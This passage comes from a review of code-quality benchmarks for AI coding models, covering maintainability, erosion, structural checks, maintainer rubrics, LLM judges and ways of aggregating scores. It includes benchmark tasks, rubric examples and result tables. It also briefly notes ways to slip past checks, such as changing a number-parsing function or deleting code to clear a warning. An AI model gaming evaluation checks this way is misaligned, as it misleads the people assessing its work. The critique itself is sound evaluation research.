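| MaintainCoder with DeepSeek-V3 | 62.5% | 29.2% | 18.6 | 0.828 |

With GPT-4o mini, MaintainCoder cut the share of changed lines from 140% to 29.4%, but the number of changed lines went up. The share fell because its programs are much longer. For example, 18 changed lines are 150% of a 12-line program but 30% of a 60-line one. Wang and colleagues prefer the percentage because, they argue, good restructuring often adds lines. But padding a program also lowers the percentage, and it raises syntax-tree similarity because extra code that nobody changes counts as similar, so Pass@5 is the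 safest of the three measures.

Even the gain in Pass@5 comes only partly from design. Removing the stage that runs and repairs the original program lowered MaintainCoder's score with GPT-4o mini from 50.5% to 40.0%, while removing the stage that reviews the design lowered it only to 49.0%. Most of the 15-point lead on these problems therefore depended on debugging the original code. The design review mattered more on one set of competition problems, where removing it lowered Pass@5 from 27.3% to 20.3%.

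### The model that makes the change

A test by change measures the modifying model as well as the code. Wang and colleagues repeated the second phase with Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-4o mini, and the same programs got quite different Pass@5 scores:

| Who wrote the original code | Changed by GPT-4o mini | Changed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.5% | 62.5% |
| MaintainCoder with GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 63.5% |
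| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.5% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted to reason step by step | 52.0% | 72.0% |
| MaintainCoder with DeepSeek-V3 | 62.5% | 75.0% |

Switching the modifying model raised the score of GPT-4o mini's code by 27 points, far more than using MaintainCoder had. MaintainCoder's lead over GPT-4o mini shrank from 15 points to 1, while its lead over DeepSeek-V3 grew from 3 points to 8.5. Prompting DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step made its code harder for GPT-4o mini to change but easier for Gemini. Wang and colleagues conclude that their findings hold for both modifying models. MaintainCoder does beat the plain models with both, but the size of its lead depends on which one makes the changes.

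Gemini probably also repaired or replaced some of the programs. GPT-4o mini had solved 44% of the original APPS problems, yet Gemini got 62.5% of the altered versions to pass, so Gemini must often have started from an incorrect program. It changed more lines per program, 26.8 versus 17.0 for GPT-4o mini. A model that rewrote everything from scratch would score about the same whatever code it received. As the models making the changes improve, Pass@5 may therefore be a weaker measure of the code they start from.

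The confound is easier to see when several models modify the same code, as in the table. If a benchmark uses only one model to modify the code, its ranking applies only to that model. None of these scores measures how easily a person could make the same change.

### SlopCodeBench: an agent extends its own program

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has the same agent write a program and then extend it several times. This exposes problems that build up over a series of changes, which MaintainBench leaves out. "Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output.

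The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. In one problem, the agent first builds a command-line tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add support for JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the program will have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

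The specifications describe only the program's commands and output, so the agent chooses the internal design. It never sees the tests. At each checkpoint it receives its earlier code but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work out the design from the code.

A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes all its tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make the program fail every later checkpoint. Orlanski and colleagues therefore also report the share of checkpoints solved without counting the earlier tests, and the share in which the program passes the core tests, which cover features that the specification explicitly mentions.

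They track two measures of structure. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It gives each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of the functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 10 and 36 lines, and two with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each. Their masses are 60, 16 and 16, and erosion is 0 because no function exceeds the complexity limit. Adding a two-line `if` to the largest function raises its complexity to 11 and its mass to 67.8. Erosion rises to 67.8 / 99.8, or 0.68. In a large program, a single function would affect erosion much less.

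The second measure is verbosity:

verbosity = lines flagged as wasteful or duplicating other code / all lines

A set of 137 rules flags wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none solved a whole problem. These are six of them:

| Model | Solved, all tests | Solved, without earlier tests | Passed core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
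|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

All of these models are older than the leading ones in PerfArena, so current agents may do better.

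Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the model wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options. Almost all the growth in verbosity came from duplicated code.

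For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects written by people. These averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents' programs averaged 0.68 and 0.44. The two groups are not very alike, because the agents wrote fairly new programs in a few large steps, while many of the human projects are mature libraries. The researchers also based some of the verbosity rules on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the rules may miss habits more typical of people.

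It is less clear that erosion makes code harder to extend. A prompt listing patterns of verbose and overengineered code to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. If eroded code were much harder to extend, GPT-5.5 should have solved more checkpoints with this prompt, but the share it solved fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The prompt may have hurt correctness in some other way, and a series of eight checkpoints or fewer may be too short for the benefits of cleaner code to show.

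In SlopCodeBench, the same agent writes and extends the code, so a poor result could mean that the agent writes code that is hard to extend or that it is bad at extending code. Giving each agent's program to a different agent halfway through would help to distinguish the two explanations.

SWE-CI, also from 2026, uses the commit histories of public projects to test how well agents maintain existing code through continuous integration, the practice of automatically testing every change. Orlanski and colleagues object that the tasks may be in training data, and that an agent working on a project designed by people doesn't face the consequences of its own early design decisions. EvoClaw, a similar benchmark, has agents build on their own earlier changes across 98 milestones. It reports pass rates falling from 80% to 38%, but does not measure the structure of the code.

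### Needle in the Repo: hidden checks on structure

A benchmark can also test whether an agent respects the design of existing code. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 21 small C++ projects written to test this. Each focuses on one of nine concerns, such as whether new code reuses existing logic or whether modules depend on each other only where they need to. The starting code allows both a clean solution and a tempting shortcut, and both give the right behaviour.

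The agent sees the starting code and an ordinary request that does not mention the concern. Its code must pass both hidden functional tests, which check the behaviour, and a hidden structural check for the shortcut. In 11 of the projects, the agent makes a series of changes, each to the code from the previous step.

In one project, the agent extends a function called `add` in three steps to handle four types of number. Of the 23 combinations of model and setup that Zhu and colleagues tested, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. All the copies work, but they fail the structural check because every new type would need another copy. The check requires a template, a single definition that C++ adapts to each type.

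This verdict is debatable because the benchmark counts one reasonable preference as the right answer. Four one-line functions are easy to read, and a plain template would also accept two text strings and join them, while the separate functions would reject them.

Another project has a module that checks filters such as "priority=3". The agent must add a shorter way of entering them, ideally by using that module. The structural check searches the code for signs of a second checker, including repeated copies of the error messages and two standard C++ features for recognising numbers. An agent could avoid detection by converting the numbers with a different function. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these text searches are meaningful only within their own project, whose code the researchers designed around the searches.

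The average pass rate was 36.2%, and the best combination reached 57.1%. Of the 483 results, about 175 passed both the functional and the structural tests, and 64 passed only the functional tests. This means about 27% of the working edits had a structural fault that the functional tests missed. The other 244 results failed the functional tests, so most of the failures were not about maintainability.

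Pass rates were lowest for controlling dependencies (4.3%) and for keeping separate responsibilities in separate parts of the code (15.2%). Each of these rates is based on only a few projects, because the 21 projects are spread over nine concerns. Setups in which the model worked as an agent averaged 45.0%, compared with 28.2% for those in which it answered directly.

### SWE-NFI: improvements from real projects

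Zhu and colleagues invented their projects, but tasks can also come from developers' own maintenance work. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses 188 improvements from merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers have reviewed and accepted, in open-source Python projects. The agent receives the code as it was before the improvement and a description of what to do, and the developers' own version serves as the reference.

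The benchmark covers documentation, error handling, use of libraries, coding style and logic patterns, which include complexity and nesting. It first checks that the agent has preserved the code's behaviour. It then applies the relevant ones of 92 automatic rules, without an LLM judge. For each category:

score = rules the code satisfies / rules in the category

improvement = score after the change − score before it

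At most 70.0% of any agent's valid outputs passed the behaviour checks. Xue and colleagues measure improvement only on the outputs that passed, so the averages for different agents may cover different tasks. EffiBench's speed ratios have the same problem.

The logic category has 14 rules, so satisfying one more raises the score by 7.1 percentage points. The developers' versions raised it by an average of 1.5 points, or roughly one extra rule in every five tasks. All eight agent setups did worse, with average gains between 0.0 and 1.3 points, but even the developers' changes had little effect on the score.

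One reason is that each rule is either satisfied or not. Cutting a function's complexity from 40 to 12 doesn't improve the result, because the limit is 10. Rewriting the nested version of `can_borrow` as the flat one would not change the result on complexity or nesting either, since both versions are within the limits. Some rules are also matters of taste, such as the ban on `while True`, a common way to write a loop in Python.

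### FrontierCode: a maintainer's rubric

Automatic rules cannot cover everything a reviewer looks for. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, created a benchmark to assess whether a project's maintainers would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The original version has 150 tasks, and most published scores use the 100 hardest, a subset called Main.

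For each task, the maintainer writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. The criteria cover six areas, and FrontierCode checks them with different methods:

| Area | Main method | A patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Hidden tests | All the tests pass |
| No damage to existing features | Commands such as the project's own test suite | The command succeeds |
| Build, linter and formatting rules | Commands | The command succeeds |
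| Quality of the agent's own tests | Running them on the original code | They fail there |
| Scope | Limits on which files and how many lines change, sometimes with an LLM check | The patch stays within the limits |
| Code quality | An LLM reviews the patch against a written criterion | The LLM's score reaches a threshold |

The agent's tests have to fail on the original code because a test that already passes there cannot detect the problem. This rules out empty tests but not all weak ones. If the task is to add a new function, any test that calls it will fail on the original code because the function does not exist yet.

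Fixed tests can also reject good solutions over details such as function names. For complex tasks, FrontierCode therefore has an LLM adapt the tests, or the code around them, to the agent's solution.

Some criteria are blockers, meaning that the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails them. The score is:

score = weight of the criteria the patch meets / weight of all criteria, or 0 if it fails any blocker

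Suppose a rubric has two blockers, correct behaviour (weight 5) and leaving unrelated files alone (weight 2), and two other criteria, naming (weight 1) and readability (weight 2). A patch that fails only on readability scores 0.8. A patch that fails only by editing an unrelated file scores 0, but would score 0.8 if the maintainer had not made that criterion a blocker.

In one task, the agent has to create a C++ function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning message in the project. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a longer message and sent the rest straight to the standard error stream. The output is the same today, but if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the message will be split between the file and standard error. This is a blocker under the rubric, and no test of the program's current output could catch it.

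To check a rubric, its author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a good solution unlike the reference to see whether it fails. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out properly. Lu and colleagues state that FrontierCode produces 81% fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark of real issues, but elsewhere in the same post they apply the 81% to all misclassifications, which also include good solutions that fail. They do not report how often the LLM reviewer agrees with the maintainers.

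Each model attempts every task five times at each reasoning effort, and the published score is its average at the effort where it scored best. In version 1.1, any run that looked up the solution online also scores 0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Epoch AI notes that the models run in different agent software, such as Claude Code or Codex, so the scores also depend on that software.

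Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on October 27, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. It also adds criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the prompt mentions only one place.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
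| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The new version separates the models much better, with 28 points between the highest and lowest scores, up from 11. Some of the drop in scores comes from the scoring rule. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each blocker would meet all five 59% of the time but all seven only 48% of the time, even if its code were no worse.

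In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition's reviewers often found unhandled edge cases in the merged versions. The benchmark's standard is therefore probably stricter than the one maintainers apply in daily work.

Cognition also trains SWE-2, one of the models it ranks. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises a score of 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's. On version 2.0, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models, so the new version does not seem to favour it. But Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders cannot check the rubrics.

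### How far to trust an LLM judge

An LLM judge can assess qualities that no rule captures, but its scores are useful only if they match human judgments. A reasonable target is for the judge to agree with a person as closely as two people agree with each other, because human reviewers also differ over what counts as readable.

Kadam cites research showing that LLM judges are biased towards longer responses, which distorts their scores. A possible cause is that training models on human preferences tends to reward length. The research Kadam cites was not about code, but a judge with the same bias would favour a function with needless checks and comments that repeat the code. The Maintainability Index mostly penalises length, so a judge and the index may disagree about two programs simply because one is longer.

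Researchers can test a judge for such biases by having it grade the same program twice, the second time with renamed variables, different formatting or a comment that adds nothing. A consistent change in the score means the judge is responding to superficial features of the code. A specific question, such as whether every warning goes through `LOG_WARNING()`, is probably less prone to these biases than a request to rate readability from 1 to 5.

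LLM judges can also disagree with static analysis. Kadam had models repeatedly revise their code to fix SonarQube's warnings. The number of warnings fell, but an LLM judge rated the revised code lower for every model. The judge may have noticed damage that SonarQube's rules do not cover, or it may have penalised harmless changes. Human ratings of the same revised programs would help determine which explanation is right.

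### Evidence from maintainers and real projects

Human reviewers are stricter than tests. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that models with high scores on SWE-bench-style benchmarks often write patches that maintainers would not accept. However, a rejection does not measure how much work a patch would cause later, because maintainers also reject patches over style or scope.

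Long-term effects are harder to study. *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (Matias, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 studies published up to the end of 2024. The studies reported both benefits, such as help with understanding and debugging code, and risks, such as incorrect or unstable output. The survey describes the evidence as fragmented, because many studies look at a single task, such as generating or summarising code, and do not follow what happens to the software afterwards.

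Data from real projects cover longer periods. Kadam describes a study of GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It compared their changes after adoption with changes in other projects over the same period. Development sped up considerably at first, but the gain faded, while the increases in static analysis warnings and code complexity lasted. Another study Kadam cites traced AI-written commits in thousands of projects and found that a substantial share of the problems those commits introduced were still in the latest version.

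Orlanski and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 321 of their human projects, comparing commits from before and after January 2024, when AI assistance was becoming common. Erosion was higher after that date in 59% of the projects, but the typical increase was only 0.014. Projects also tend to erode as they age, so AI may not be the cause.

All three studies of real projects measure the state of the code, not the time people spent maintaining it. A randomised experiment could measure maintenance time directly by having developers make the same change to either an AI-assisted or an unassisted version of a program, without knowing which version they had.

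## Turning the checks into a score

A benchmark run produces thousands of results, at least one for every program. The benchmark's designers have to reduce these to a few numbers before anyone can compare models. They must decide how much credit to give an incorrect program for its speed or style, whether to merge different properties into one score, and whether to tell the model what they will measure. Any of these decisions can change which model ranks highest.

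### What to do with incorrect programs

A fast program that returns the wrong answer is useless, so most benchmarks measure quality only for programs that pass the functional tests. A model therefore has no quality measurements for the tasks it failed. Designers can leave those tasks out of the model's average, count each failure as zero, or compare models only on the tasks that all of them solved.

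Here are invented quality scores, from 0 to 100, for three models on five tasks:

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 90 | 80 |
| 2 | 60 | 90 | 80 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 | Wrong |
| 4 | 50 | 30 | Wrong |
| 5 | 40 | Wrong | Wrong |

Each rule puts a different model first:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out wrong programs | 52 | 60 | **80** |
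| Count wrong programs as zero | **52** | 48 | 32 |
| Use only tasks that all three solved | 60 | **90** | 80 |

Model C ranks highest under the first rule because it solved only the two easiest tasks. Huang and colleagues noticed the same problem in EffiBench's averages, where weaker models got better speed ratios.

Counting failures as zero, as ENAMEL's eff@k does, better reflects what to expect from a model on a random task. But the score combines how often the code works with how good it is, so a model could score 48 by writing mediocre code on every task or excellent code on half of them. The rule also works only when zero is the worst possible score, so it can't be applied directly to cyclomatic complexity, where lower is better.

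The fairest way to compare models' code is on the tasks that every model solved, but this leaves out the hard tasks, and the result depends on which models are included. Without model C, the shared set grows to four tasks, and B's lead over A shrinks from 30 points to 5.

When a model edits existing code, a failed edit can instead be scored as if the developer had rejected it. *NoFunEval* (Singhal, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can speed up working programs, and assigns a speedup of 1 to any edit that breaks the program or slows it down. This is realistic for a developer who tests every edit, but the average speedup then doesn't show how often the model breaks code.

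Failures can have an extreme effect on a quality score. *Beyond Correctness* reports the average Maintainability Index for 28 models on 100 class-writing tasks. CodeLlama-34B-Python had the highest average (85.3) but the lowest correctness (19.2%), while o1-mini had the lowest average (64.4) but the highest correctness (70.1%). If the averages include wrong programs, unfinished classes probably raised CodeLlama's index. Otherwise, its average covers only the few classes it wrote correctly.

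### CodeAssay: auditing the labels first

All three rules depend on knowing which programs are correct. In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) checked this before scoring anything. Their benchmark has 185 Python tasks in ten areas, such as databases, web programming and concurrency. Seven commercial models attempted every task under a standard prompt and under one that also asked for secure code, giving 14 combinations of model and prompt.

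One of the researchers, who had not written the tasks, tried to break every reference solution and test suite. Of the 138 tasks in the first batch, 87 had at least one defect. For 59, the researcher found a wrong solution that passed the tests. In 28, the tests required behaviour that the description didn't mention, and in 7 the reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests. The team dropped three of the defective tasks and repaired the rest.

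Siddeeq and colleagues graded the same stored programs with the old and new tests. The old tests covered 135 of the final tasks, which gave 135 × 14 = 1,890 programs to compare. The verdict changed for 170 of them (9.0%), with 83 going from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall pass rate rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%. But the gap between the best and worst models under the standard prompt roughly doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 points. Each changed verdict also moves a program into or out of the quality averages.

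The new tests still miss some errors. The researchers checked them with mutation testing, which makes small changes to a reference solution, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and counts how many of the altered versions the tests reject. The tests used for grading rejected 74.8% of 4,008 altered versions. Some of the versions that passed may behave the same as the original, so the share of faulty versions rejected could be higher.

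The correctness scores also aren't quite pass@1. Each task has public tests, which the model could see, and hidden tests for grading. If a model's first program failed the public tests, the model received the error report and one chance to repair the program. This raised GPT-4o's score from 83.2% to 87.0%. For GPT-4o mini, repairs fixed four tasks on the hidden tests and broke three others.

Siddeeq and colleagues measured code quality only on the 120 tasks that all 14 combinations of model and prompt solved. GPT-4o mini with the security prompt solved just 139 tasks, and that combination alone excluded 46. The quality results therefore cover only the easier two thirds of the benchmark.

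The table gives the results under the standard prompt. Correctness is measured on all 185 tasks, and the style columns count violations found by Flake8, a Python linter, per 100 lines of code on the 120 shared tasks.

| Model | Correct | All style violations | Without whitespace rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.9% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.8% | 44.50 | 0.57 |
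| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.1% | 42.24 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 5.09 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4o | 87.0% | 16.85 | 4.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.3% | 20.10 | 4.26 |

The two Claude 4.5 models have by far the worst style when all the rules are counted. More than 98% of their violations are whitespace, nearly all of it spaces on otherwise blank lines, which readers are unlikely to notice and a formatter would remove. Without the whitespace rules, the two models move from the last two places to third and fourth. Siddeeq and colleagues say the ranking inverts, but the top two models keep their places. The new order matches the order by correctness except for two swapped neighbouring pairs.

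The full style count also separated the models best, with statistically significant differences for 19 of the 21 pairs, compared with 12 for correctness and 7 for cyclomatic complexity. A measure can therefore reliably separate models even when it measures something that hardly matters.

### Requiring every check at once

A joint score counts a program only if it passes every check. Suppose 80% of a model's programs pass a speed check, 70% pass a robustness check and 90% pass a maintainability check. If the checks were independent, the share passing all three would be 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 50.4%.

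If 20 of 100 programs fail on speed, 30 on robustness and 10 on maintainability, the share that passes all three checks can be anywhere from 40% to 70%. It is 40% when no program fails more than one check, because 60 programs fail in total. It is 70% when every program that fails on speed or maintainability also fails on robustness, because only 30 programs fail.

The checks are unlikely to be independent. A difficult task or a misread description can make a program fail several checks together, which raises the joint score above the product of the separate rates. Conflicts between properties, like the one between input checks and complexity in HumanEval-NFR, lower the joint score. This score can't be calculated from the separate rates, so a benchmark has to count the programs that pass every check.

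Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, provide data for a rough test of independence. They added five checkable instructions, such as a maximum line length, to each problem in BigCodeBench (practical programming tasks) and LiveCodeBench (programming contests). They report how often each model follows one instruction and how often it follows all five. If the instructions were independent and equally difficult, the rate for all five would be the rate for one raised to the fifth power. The table compares this prediction with the actual results, in percent, when models received all the instructions in one prompt:

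| Model | Problems | Follows one | Predicted for all five | Actual for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | BigCodeBench | 88.8 | 55.1 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5 | BigCodeBench | 82.9 | 39.1 | 34.4 |
| Kimi K2 | BigCodeBench | 85.0 | 44.4 | 30.2 |
| Claude 4 Opus | LiveCodeBench | 78.9 | 30.5 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 82.2 | 37.5 | 41.0 |
| Kimi K2 | LiveCodeBench | 62.8 | 9.7 | 11.9 |

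The prediction based on one instruction is too high on BigCodeBench and too low on LiveCodeBench. Zhong and colleagues found that models follow the first instruction in a prompt best, so the prediction should be too high. It is still too low on LiveCodeBench, probably because a model that breaks one instruction on a problem tends to break others too. On BigCodeBench, Kimi K2 beats GPT-5 with one instruction but loses to it with five.

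*Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reversals. On CodeIF, another test of coding instructions, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-thinking followed 79.5% of the individual instructions and its Seed-1.8-thinking followed 67.6%. But Seed-1.8-thinking followed every instruction in 36.2% of the prompts, compared with 20.4% for Seed-1.6-thinking. This can happen if one model makes a single mistake in most prompts, while the other fails badly on some and makes no mistakes on the rest. The per-instruction score suits a user who will fix small violations by hand, and the joint score suits one who would reject the code for any violation.

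A joint score also tends to follow its hardest check, as HumanEval-NFR's overall score followed robustness.

### Weighted sums and separate scores

A weighted sum, such as RAL-Bench's, lets a strength make up for a weakness. This is reasonable for line length and comments, but it can also give a good score to a very readable program with a security hole.

Even equal weights affect the overall score. The published overall scores in *Beyond Correctness* are consistent with averaging the measures within each of four dimensions (correctness, readability, maintainability and efficiency), then averaging the four results. The Maintainability Index is one of two maintainability measures, so it counts for one eighth of the total. CodeLlama-34B-Python's index of 85.3 contributes 10.7 points, almost half of an overall score of 23.6. The model's other measures range from 2.2 to 26.7, while the index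 is above 60 for every model in the study.

Zhong and colleagues derived weights from human preferences instead of choosing them. They used ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and which had more than 800,000 votes on coding questions. They then looked for the mixture that best correlated with the ratings:

score = α × rate of following one instruction + (1 − α) × pass@1

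On the BigCodeBench problems, the best α was 0.4 by Pearson correlation and 0.7 by Spearman correlation. Mixtures of the two measures did better than either alone on both sets of problems. This is weak evidence for combining them, because the search includes α = 0 and α = 1, so the best mixture can never do worse than either measure alone. The gap between 0.4 and 0.7 suggests that the data don't determine the weights. LMArena voters may not run the code they judge, so their votes could undervalue correctness.

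Siddeeq and colleagues kept their measures separate because they could not justify any set of weights from their data. Kadam also keeps the properties separate and treats correctness as a control, so a technique that makes code more readable but breaks it does not count as an improvement. Separate scores make it harder to choose a single winner, but readers can apply their own weights, which they cannot do with only a total.

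### Naming the property in the prompt

A benchmark can leave a property such as speed out of the prompt, which measures default quality, or ask for it, which measures requested quality. Default quality is what most users get, while requested quality shows whether a model can produce the property when asked.

RACE, the benchmark in *Beyond Correctness*, mostly measures requested quality. Its prompts specify requirements such as a maximum of 60 characters per line and 20 lines per function, a naming style, comments on every line or every function, or a solution split into exactly two functions. The code must be correct and meet the requirement. Some requests are unusual, such as names in the style `countItems` where Python programmers would write `count_items`. Several models followed that instruction less than 30% of the time. This shows a lack of flexibility, but code that ignored the instruction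 could be just as readable, or more readable to a Python programmer.

A score for requested quality is harder to inflate by memorising solutions. The researchers deliberately trained a small model on the benchmark's own source problems. Its accuracy on the four sources rose to between 89% and 98%, compared with 7% to 33% for the same model trained on other data. Its overall RACE score rose much less, from 19.1 to 43.8, and it became worse at following the requirements.

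SWE-IF's instructions come mainly from Ruff, a popular Python linter with more than 800 rules. Zhong and colleagues narrowed them to 30, each with a program that checks whether the code complies. They removed most instructions that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed over 90% of the time. The scores therefore measure how well models follow difficult instructions, and are weak evidence of how tidy their code usually is.

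NoFunEval also names the property, but its tasks are edits to existing code. Its tasks on response time and resource use come from Android apps that need particular devices to run, so Singhal and colleagues score those edits with DiffBLEU, which measures how closely the text of the model's changes matches the developer's.

For maintainability and security, they multiply this similarity by the result of CodeQL, a static analysis tool:

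score = similarity to the reference edit × (1 if CodeQL's warning is gone, otherwise 0)

CodeQL alone would not be enough, because a model can remove a warning by deleting the code that caused it. With the formula, an edit that removes the warning and has a similarity of 0.6 to the reference scores 0.6. But an equally good fix that the reference's author did not think of might have a similarity of 0.2 and would score only 0.2.

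Singhal and colleagues defend DiffBLEU by showing that models with higher scores pass CodeQL's checks more often, with a Pearson correlation of 0.91 for maintainability and 0.72 for security. They suggest that the security correlation is lower because there are more ways to fix a vulnerability. Both correlations compare averages for whole models, so they do not show that the score is accurate for any particular edit. Chen and colleagues had found that BLEU, the older text-overlap score, often ranked incorrect programs above correct ones.

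### Wording, workflow and detail

A requested-quality score also depends on the wording of the request. *RobuNFR* gives an example with problem 83 of HumanEval, which asks how many n-digit numbers start or end with 1. When the prompt didn't mention speed, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote code that checked every n-digit number and ran out of time. Asked to "optimize for performance", it used a fast but wrong formula, which gives 28 for two-digit numbers instead of 18. Asked to keep performance in mind, it found the right formula.

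The researchers had GPT-4o mini write ten prompt wordings for each of four properties, to avoid introducing their own biases. With no property in the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 67.8% of the MBPP problems, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs. When the prompt asked for error handling, the average fell to 42.9%, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points between wordings. A benchmark that used only one of the ten wordings could therefore have reported a score well above or below that average.

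The timing of the request also matters. The researchers either named the property in the original prompt or asked the model to improve code it had already written. The table shows the results for code design, averaged over six model versions from 2023 and 2024. Code smells are per ten lines of code.

| When the prompt asked for good design | HumanEval pass@1 | Smells | MBPP pass@1 | Smells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
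| Never | 84.6% | 0.18 | 71.6% | 0.15 |
| In the original prompt | 81.7% | 0.10 | 69.5% | 0.13 |
| In a follow-up prompt | 72.4% | 0.06 | 53.5% | 0.05 |

The follow-up prompt gave the cleanest code but broke many more programs, perhaps because the paper's template for it includes the code but not the original task description. In SWE-IF, models also followed more instructions when they received them one at a time, but their code was correct less often. For example, o4-mini followed all five instructions on 32.6% of the LiveCodeBench problems when it received them one at a time, compared with 27.2% when it received them together. Its pass@1 was 81.0% without instructions, about 71% when it received them together, and about 68% when it received them one at a time.

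Pereira tested whether more detailed requests help. GPT-5.4 received either a one-line request, a paragraph based on ISO/IEC 25010 with specific constraints, or the same content as JSON. The paragraph reduced Pylint convention warnings per ten lines for all four properties, for example from 0.88 to 0.69 when the request was for performance. The warning rate also varied less with the wording of the request. The JSON version did about as well, so the content mattered more than the format.

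Part of this gain comes from dividing by the length of the code. When the request was to avoid code smells, the paragraph lowered the rate of warnings from 0.67 to 0.53 per ten lines, but the code became 29% longer, so the total stayed at roughly 190 warnings. This may help explain why Kadam found that asking for quality in a single attempt raised the number of warnings. Kadam used a different tool and counted warnings without dividing by length.

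The detailed paragraph did not improve correctness. When it asked for error handling, 76.0% of programs passed an extended set of tests, compared with 81.0% for the one-line request. The code also contained more exception-handling statements, 1.18 per ten lines instead of 0.99. Pereira attributes the lower pass rate to the added exceptions, which HumanEval's exact-output tests reject.

Some of those failures are the model's fault. *RobuNFR* describes a function that must check whether three sides form a right-angled triangle. The task description gives the sides 1, 2 and 3 as an example that should return False. A model that had been asked for error handling raised an exception instead, because those sides do not form a triangle. That is usually sensible, but here it breaks an explicit requirement, so the test was right to reject it.

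### When asking for one property worsens another

Few studies are set up to find such conflicts. In Kadam's review, only 70 of 628 measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. When studies do check, the results can differ between benchmarks. In *RobuNFR*, asking for performance increased readability warnings by 23.5% on MBPP but reduced them by 20.7% on HumanEval.

CodeAssay's security prompt had a more consistent effect. It told models to validate all inputs, avoid certain dangerous functions and handle errors without revealing internal details. The table shows average cyclomatic complexity and program length on the 120 shared tasks:

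| Model | Complexity, standard prompt | Complexity, security prompt | Lines, standard prompt | Lines, security prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.93 | 6.60 | 16.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.80 | 5.83 | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.45 | 8.08 | 20.5 | 32.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.50 | 7.81 | 20.5 | 28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.76 | 8.43 | 20.6 | 28.4 |
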